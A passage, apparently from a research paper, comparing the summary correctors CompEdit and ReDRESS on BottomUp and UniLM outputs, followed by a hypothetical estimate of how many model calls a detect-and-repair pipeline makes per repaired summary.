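| BottomUp | 43.3 | 79.7 | 41 | 54 | 85 |

CompEdit removed unsupported names from all four systems' summaries, but nearly half the links in BottomUp's summaries remained unsupported. Many of those summaries were too poor to fix by deletion. ReDRESS did much better on them because it can replace almost the whole text. It also raised BottomUp's ROUGE-1 against cleaned references from 26.3 to 31.6, whereas the score of UniLM, a stronger summariser, fell slightly from 40.7 to 40.3. A corrector that can be applied to any summariser may therefore be the wrong choice for a new one.

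When the summariser improves, each repair also takes more model calls. Suppose the pipeline with one model and three-sentence summaries detects 70% of unfaithful summaries, repairs 60% of those, and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If 10% of summaries are unfaithful, it makes about 77 calls for every summary it repairs. If a new summariser lowers that share to 2%, it makes about 370, because the detector still has to check every sentence.
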